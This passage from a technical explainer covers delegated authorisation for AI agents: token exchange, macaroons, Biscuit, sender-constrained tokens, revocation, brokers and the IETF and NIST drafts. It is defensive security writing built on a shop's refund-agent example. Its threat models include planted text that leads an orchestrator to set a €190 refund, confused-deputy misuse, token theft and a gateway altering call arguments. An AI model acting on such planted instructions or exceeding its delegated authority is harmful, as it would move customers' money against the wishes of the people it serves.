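5. The payments server reads both names, looks up the clerk's €200 limit and logs who did what for whom.

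This restores the two names that a shared token hides, but it doesn't let the payments server confirm that authority shrank as it was delegated. As Asor points out, under RFC 8693 a server bases its decision on the subject and the current actor, while any earlier actors are recorded only for later audits. The payments server has to trust the authorisation server to have issued a narrower token each time. *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026) proposed requiring some reduction in authority at every exchange, but that version expired in August 2026.

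Tool servers can use the same method when they call another service. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends it in place of token passthrough. For a server made up of several internal programs, the paper also recommends transaction tokens, each of which covers a single operation and its details. If the payments server used one internally for the €80 refund, someone who found the token in a log couldn't use it to request €190.

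Each exchange takes a request to the authorisation server, so a long chain needs several, and delegation stops whenever that server is down.

### Narrowing a token without a server

Some token formats let the holder add limits alone. Macaroons, which date from 2014, do this with HMAC, a function that combines a key and a piece of text into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key, or work backwards from the code to the key. The issuer has a secret key *k* and creates a token with the code

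*t*₀ = HMAC(*k*, token identifier)

To restrict the token to one order, the orchestrator uses *t*₀ as the key for the next code:

*t*₁ = HMAC(*t*₀, "order 5120 only")

The delegating agent sends the refund agent the identifier, the text of the limit and *t*₁, but keeps *t*₀. The refund agent can add a limit of its own by computing *t*₂ = HMAC(*t*₁, "at most €80"). It can't remove the limit that restricts it to order 5120, because doing so requires *t*₀. The payments server has *k*, so it can recompute each code in turn and compare the last one with the code it received.

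The server needs *k* to check a macaroon, and anyone with *k* can also create one. If both tool servers used the same key, an attacker who broke into the customer-records server could create refund tokens. The shop can give each server its own key, but an agent that uses both servers then needs two macaroons.

Biscuit, a newer format, uses public-key signatures instead. The issuer signs a first block of permissions, and each later holder can append a signed block of limits. A server can check the whole chain with the issuer's public key, which can't be used to create tokens. Biscuit expresses limits as small logic programs, so the server has to run rules that other parties wrote and should cap their running time.

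In both formats, adding a limit creates a second token and leaves the first one valid. The orchestrator still holds *t*₀ after it has sent *t*₁, so an attacker who breaks into the orchestrator gets the less restricted token.

### Tying each token to one agent

A narrow token can still leak, so it helps to make it sender-constrained as well. Two OAuth extensions do this by tying the token to a private key that the agent holds.

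With mutual TLS, the refund agent proves that it has its key while opening the encrypted connection to the payments server. On an ordinary web connection, only the server proves this. The token contains a fingerprint of the agent's certificate, which the server compares with the certificate on the connection. Kasselman and colleagues warn that the method fails if a gateway or proxy is between them. The agent's connection ends at the gateway, which opens a new one to the server.

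DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, puts the proof in each request. The agent signs a short statement containing the request's method and address, the time and a unique number, and the server checks the signature against a key fingerprint in the token. This works through a gateway, but the statement doesn't cover the request body, which contains an MCP call's arguments. A compromised gateway could change €80 to €190 and the signature would still be valid.

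Either extension also prevents token forwarding. If the orchestrator's token works only with the orchestrator's key, a developer can't save time by copying the token to the refund agent.

The refund agent still needs a way to get its key, and storing the key in a configuration file would add another long-lived secret to protect. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a standard for giving each running program, or workload, its own identity. SPIRE, the software that implements it, gets facts about a program from the operating system or cloud platform, such as which container it runs in, and compares them with the shop's records. If they match, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate in the refund agent's name and automatically replaces it before it expires.

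The shop benefits only if it runs its agents as separate programs. If all three shared one process, they would probably share one certificate too, and the payments server again couldn't tell them apart.

Workload identity is limited because, as Otsuka and colleagues put it, it authenticates "the container and not the content". For example, a refund agent keeps the same certificate even when its model is following planted text.

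### Revoking a branch of the chain

If the shop revokes the orchestrator's token at 14:02, the refund agent's token should stop working too. Token exchange doesn't guarantee this, because it produces a separate token that can remain valid until 14:05. Under Cruz's proposal, each new token would have recorded its parent's identifier so that an authorisation server could revoke a token along with all its descendants, but this revocation was optional.

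AgentCap, the tool gate that checks where a value came from, also handles delegation. As Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao describe it, each token carries its delegation chain, and on every call the gateway checks the signatures, the limits and whether any token in the chain has been revoked. AgentCap also revokes tokens automatically, based on a trust score for each agent. The score starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% whenever the gateway refuses a call or the operator's software reports something abnormal. After two such events the score is 0.39, and the agent loses permission to change data. After a third it is 0.27, and the agent loses all its permissions. This would give a thief few chances to probe for gaps, but an honest agent with a badly written policy would lose its permissions just as quickly.

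Revocation also works in the narrower direction. With separate tokens, the shop can cut off the records agent while the refund agent carries on.

### What four common tools provide

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examined how much of this agent software provides by default. They assumed that an attacker controls everything the agent's model writes, and considered four threats:

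- An agent uses its legitimate authority for the attacker's purpose, as a confused deputy.
- An attacker steals a token and uses it elsewhere.
- Planted text leads an agent to acquire or use permissions that its task doesn't require.
- An attacker takes over a sub-agent that has more authority than its task needs.

They derived eight requirements from these and judged which of nine existing standards could meet each one. OpenID Connect, in the fourth row, is a login standard built on OAuth.

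| Requirement | Standards that can fully provide it | MCP's access rules |
|---|---|---|
| Trace each token back to a person's grant | Token exchange, macaroons, Biscuit | Partly |
| Narrow authority at each step | Macaroons, Biscuit | No |
| Tie each credential to one program | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP | Partly |
| Keep credentials short-lived | OAuth, OpenID Connect, token exchange, SPIFFE | Yes |
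| Replace keys automatically | SPIFFE | Partly or no |
| Deliver revocations promptly | None | Partly or no |
| Keep a complete log that reveals tampering | None | Partly or no |
| Make decisions outside the model | OAuth, macaroons, Biscuit | Partly |

The paper rates MCP differently in two places on three requirements, which are marked "Partly or no". No standard meets all eight requirements, so a developer has to combine several. Dantuluri and Sundi found no standard method for doing that at each handover between agents.

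They then assessed four widely used tools. They ran LangGraph with a script in place of the model and checked whether calls outside the agent's task went through. They inspected the code that executes tools in CrewAI and AutoGen, two other frameworks for building teams of agents, and read the July 2026 specification for MCP. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight requirements by default and left all four threats open. MCP gave partial protection against stolen tokens and none against the other three threats.

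The finding on LangGraph is the best supported, because Mellafe Zuvic reached the same conclusion independently from the code. The ratings for MCP depend more on judgement. MCP gets partial credit on stolen tokens for its audience check, but that check doesn't stop a thief from using the refund agent's token at the payments server. The ratings also describe MCP's authorisation scheme, which developers can leave out.

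None of the three frameworks is presented as controlling access, and a developer can add all of these protections. The result shows what protection the frameworks provide by default, but it doesn't measure how exposed companies are in practice.

### A broker between agents and tools

To show that the pieces fit together, Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a broker that serves as a policy enforcement point, in about 160 lines of Python. Each agent has a SPIFFE-style identity. When the orchestrator delegates, the broker issues a new token that is narrower, short-lived and usable only by the receiving agent. When the refund agent calls a tool, the broker decides whether to allow the call without involving the model. It checks the token's signature and whether the token has been revoked, belongs to the caller and permits the call.

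They compared the broker with a system of their own that gave every agent the same broad bearer token and let the model decide what was allowed. All four attacks succeeded against that system, and the broker blocked all four. The other tests gave these results:

- The broker withstood 11 attacks on its own design, such as removing a limit from a token or using the child of a revoked one.
- It accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens.
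- In 2,000 randomly generated scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could perform 1.5 actions on average. With the shared bearer token, it could perform all 8,100 actions in the simulated environment.
- A decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, and issuing a narrower token about 5.4.

The large numbers are less informative than they look. The comparison system met none of the eight requirements, so it was bound to fail. Nobody can guess a sound signature in 200,000 attempts, or even in many billions, so that part of the evaluation is a test for programming errors. The 8,100 is the size of the environment Dantuluri and Sundi created, and the 1.5 is the average size of the tasks they assigned. They acknowledge that the ratio depends on these choices, and they put more weight on their finding that a sub-agent's reach stayed the size of its task however large the environment was. This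 is an advantage for a company that keeps adding tools.

The 2.6 microseconds cover only the check. A broker on another machine would add a network request, which usually takes hundreds of times longer but is still short compared with the seconds a model may take to respond.

Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells LLM Shield, a product that controls what agents may do. They have not released the broker's code, and they haven't yet connected the broker to any of the frameworks or tested it with a live model. Their experiment supports the claim that the design is consistent and takes little compute, but it can't show how hard it would be to describe a company's real tools and tasks precisely enough for the broker to narrow any authority.

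### Tokens that carry their own history

A tool server can do the broker's checks itself if the token contains the whole delegation chain. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, describes such a design, the Agent Identity Protocol, and provides working code for MCP. AIP uses Biscuit for chains and an ordinary signed token for single calls. In one example, an orchestrator may use any tool and spend up to $5. It lets a research agent search and browse for up to $0.50, and that agent lets a temporary helper search for up to $0.10. Every handover must include a reason, and the last agent can add a signed record of the result and its cost. The tool server needs the first issuer's public key but doesn't have to contact an authorisation server about each call.

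Prakash measured the overhead of the longer tokens. Each handover added 340 to 380 bytes, so a token with five handovers was under 2.5 kilobytes. Checking such a token took 0.45 milliseconds in Python and 0.75 in Rust. In a test where one agent delegated to another and both used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP took 2.35 of 2,749 milliseconds, or 0.086%. That test had ten runs on a single machine, so it leaves out real network delays, but the cryptography is almost certainly fast enough.

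AIP also rejected all 600 attempts in a security test, which made 100 attempts of each of six kinds. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six kinds. It did not stop attempts that exceeded the permitted number of handovers or left the reason blank, because ordinary tokens have no rules about either. The comparison therefore partly measures whether other tokens have AIP's features.

AIP's tokens name their intended holder, but that alone doesn't stop someone who copies a token from using it until it expires. Prakash relies on the encryption of the connection to prevent this. Version 1 has no working way to revoke tokens and relies instead on their expiring in less than an hour. Budgets apply to each token separately, so AIP would not stop the three sub-agents from paying out €600.

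AIP publishes an agent's public key in a signed file on its owner's website. Prakash argues that the signature would expose a forged file, but an attacker who has taken over the website could replace the key and sign the file with the new one. As with A2A's agent cards, only a server that already has the genuine key could detect the forgery.

*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) takes a similar approach. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. An agent can narrow a token offline to certain tools and argument values, such as order 5120. For each call, it must also sign a statement that includes the tool and the exact arguments. A thief with only the token can't make that signature, and a gateway can't change the arguments without invalidating it.

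| | AIP | Niyikiza's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Agent can narrow a token offline | Yes | Yes |
| Agent must prove it has its key on each call | No | Yes |
| Someone copies a complete refund request and sends it again | The token doesn't prevent it | The server must remember past requests and refuse |
| Revoking a single token | No working system in version 1 | Not covered |
| Spending limit across several sub-agents | Left to other software | Left to other software |

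The third row matters most for payments. In Niyikiza's draft, a copied request stays usable for about a minute because the server has to allow for differences between clocks. This is harmless for a lookup, but for anything irreversible, the draft requires the server to record the number of each signed statement and refuse any repeat. Even "offline" checking therefore needs a shared record if the shop runs several copies of its payments server.

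Niyikiza works for Tenuo, which develops the draft's reference software. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and this one expires on 17 December 2026 unless a new version replaces it. The whole scheme depends on its rules for comparing limits, and formal verification of those rules was still in progress in June.

### A central broker or offline checks

Asor describes the two designs as complementary, differing only in whether a server sits in the path of each request, but their drawbacks are quite different.

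A broker can reject a revoked token on the next call, keep a running total for all sub-agents, and write a single log. But if the broker fails, every agent stops, and an attacker who takes it over can issue any token. Two companies whose agents work together also have to agree on who runs it.

Offline checks keep working during an outage and across company boundaries, but they make access harder to revoke. Asor has servers download lists of revoked tokens, so a stolen token keeps working until the next download. Every tool server must also implement the checks correctly itself, which is demanding given how many servers get ordinary OAuth wrong. Because the delegation chain is readable, each server that receives it learns which agents took part and what limits they had.

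In *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) prefer, in most cases, to check online whether a token is still valid. Their example is a holiday planner with a budget of $5,000 that gives a flight-booking agent $1,500. The user can stop everything by revoking the planner's token, but only if the airline checks whether that token is still valid. They consider the extra delay acceptable now that networks are nearly always available.

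Checking each call online seems right for the shop's refunds because the shop owns all the agents and servers, a refund is hard to reverse, and nobody will notice a few more milliseconds. Online checks can also be combined with signed tokens, as in AgentCap, whose tokens contain a signed chain and whose gateway checks revocation and the remaining budget on each call. For reading the status of an order, the shop could accept a token that lasts five minutes and check it offline.

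### What narrowing cannot stop

An agent can do harm without exceeding the permissions in its token. For example, an agent authorised to refund €80 on order 5120 can issue that refund even if nothing was wrong with the order. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker blocks a confused deputy attack only if the attacker's goal requires permissions that the token doesn't grant, so the payments server still has to check each refund against the shop's records.

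Niyikiza points out that a compromised agent in the middle of a chain can choose limits that suit an attacker while still obeying the narrowing rule. Suppose the planted note causes the orchestrator's model to set the refund at €190. The orchestrator then creates a properly narrowed token for €190 on order 5120, which is within the clerk's €200 limit. The shop should therefore have ordinary code set the limits, using the order number from the clerk's form and the price from the shop's own database.

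Sender-constrained tokens protect against token theft only if the attacker can't also use the agent's identity. When Dantuluri and Sundi let an attacker present the victim's workload identity along with the stolen token, the broker accepted the call. They expected this result and state the assumption behind it. An attacker who controls the refund agent's machine can use the key there without stealing anything.

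Even if each token in a chain is narrower than the last, it can still be too broad if the first one was. A clerk who expects a busy afternoon might let the orchestrator refund any order until 18:00. Choosing a better grant requires knowing in advance what a task will need, and Kasselman and colleagues' recommendations don't cover how to translate a task into a list of permissions. When an unforeseen step comes up, they suggest that the authorisation server ask the user, for example through a notification on the user's phone. They consider a "yes" in the agent's own chat insufficient, because the authorisation server has to issue the permission.

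### Standards in progress

In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found no standard in use for verifying a chain of several delegations. But IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), itself a proposal, counts several dozen individual drafts on agent identity or delegation. It also reports that the IETF's OAuth group received a new charter in June that explicitly covers agents acting for users.

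The recommendations by Kasselman and colleagues have progressed further than most. They combine existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, and define no new protocol. The IETF's workload identity group has adopted the document, and the group's own version had replaced their draft by September. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the text, which may still change a great deal and may never become a standard.

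The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from 5 February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose a project to demonstrate how companies can apply identity standards to agents. They list OAuth, MCP and SPIFFE among the candidates, and plan a practical guide with example systems built from commercial products. Most of the paper consists of questions, including how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict and how to tie an agent's actions to a person's approval. Galluzzo (2026), one of the paper's four authors, said in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference talk on 10 November, that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

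OWASP, a software-security non-profit, has concentrated on describing risks. Dantuluri and Sundi list its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* (December 2025), a June 2026 report on the state of agent security, and a new edition, from August, of its ten main risks for language-model applications. Otsuka and colleagues note that the agentic list gives guidance on reducing each risk but doesn't define a way for agents to prove their identity.

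NIST's project will start with agents inside a single organisation, like the shop's three agents, and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. If the refund agent began passing tasks to a courier company's agent to arrange returns, the shop would have to decide for itself which of the courier's tokens to accept.
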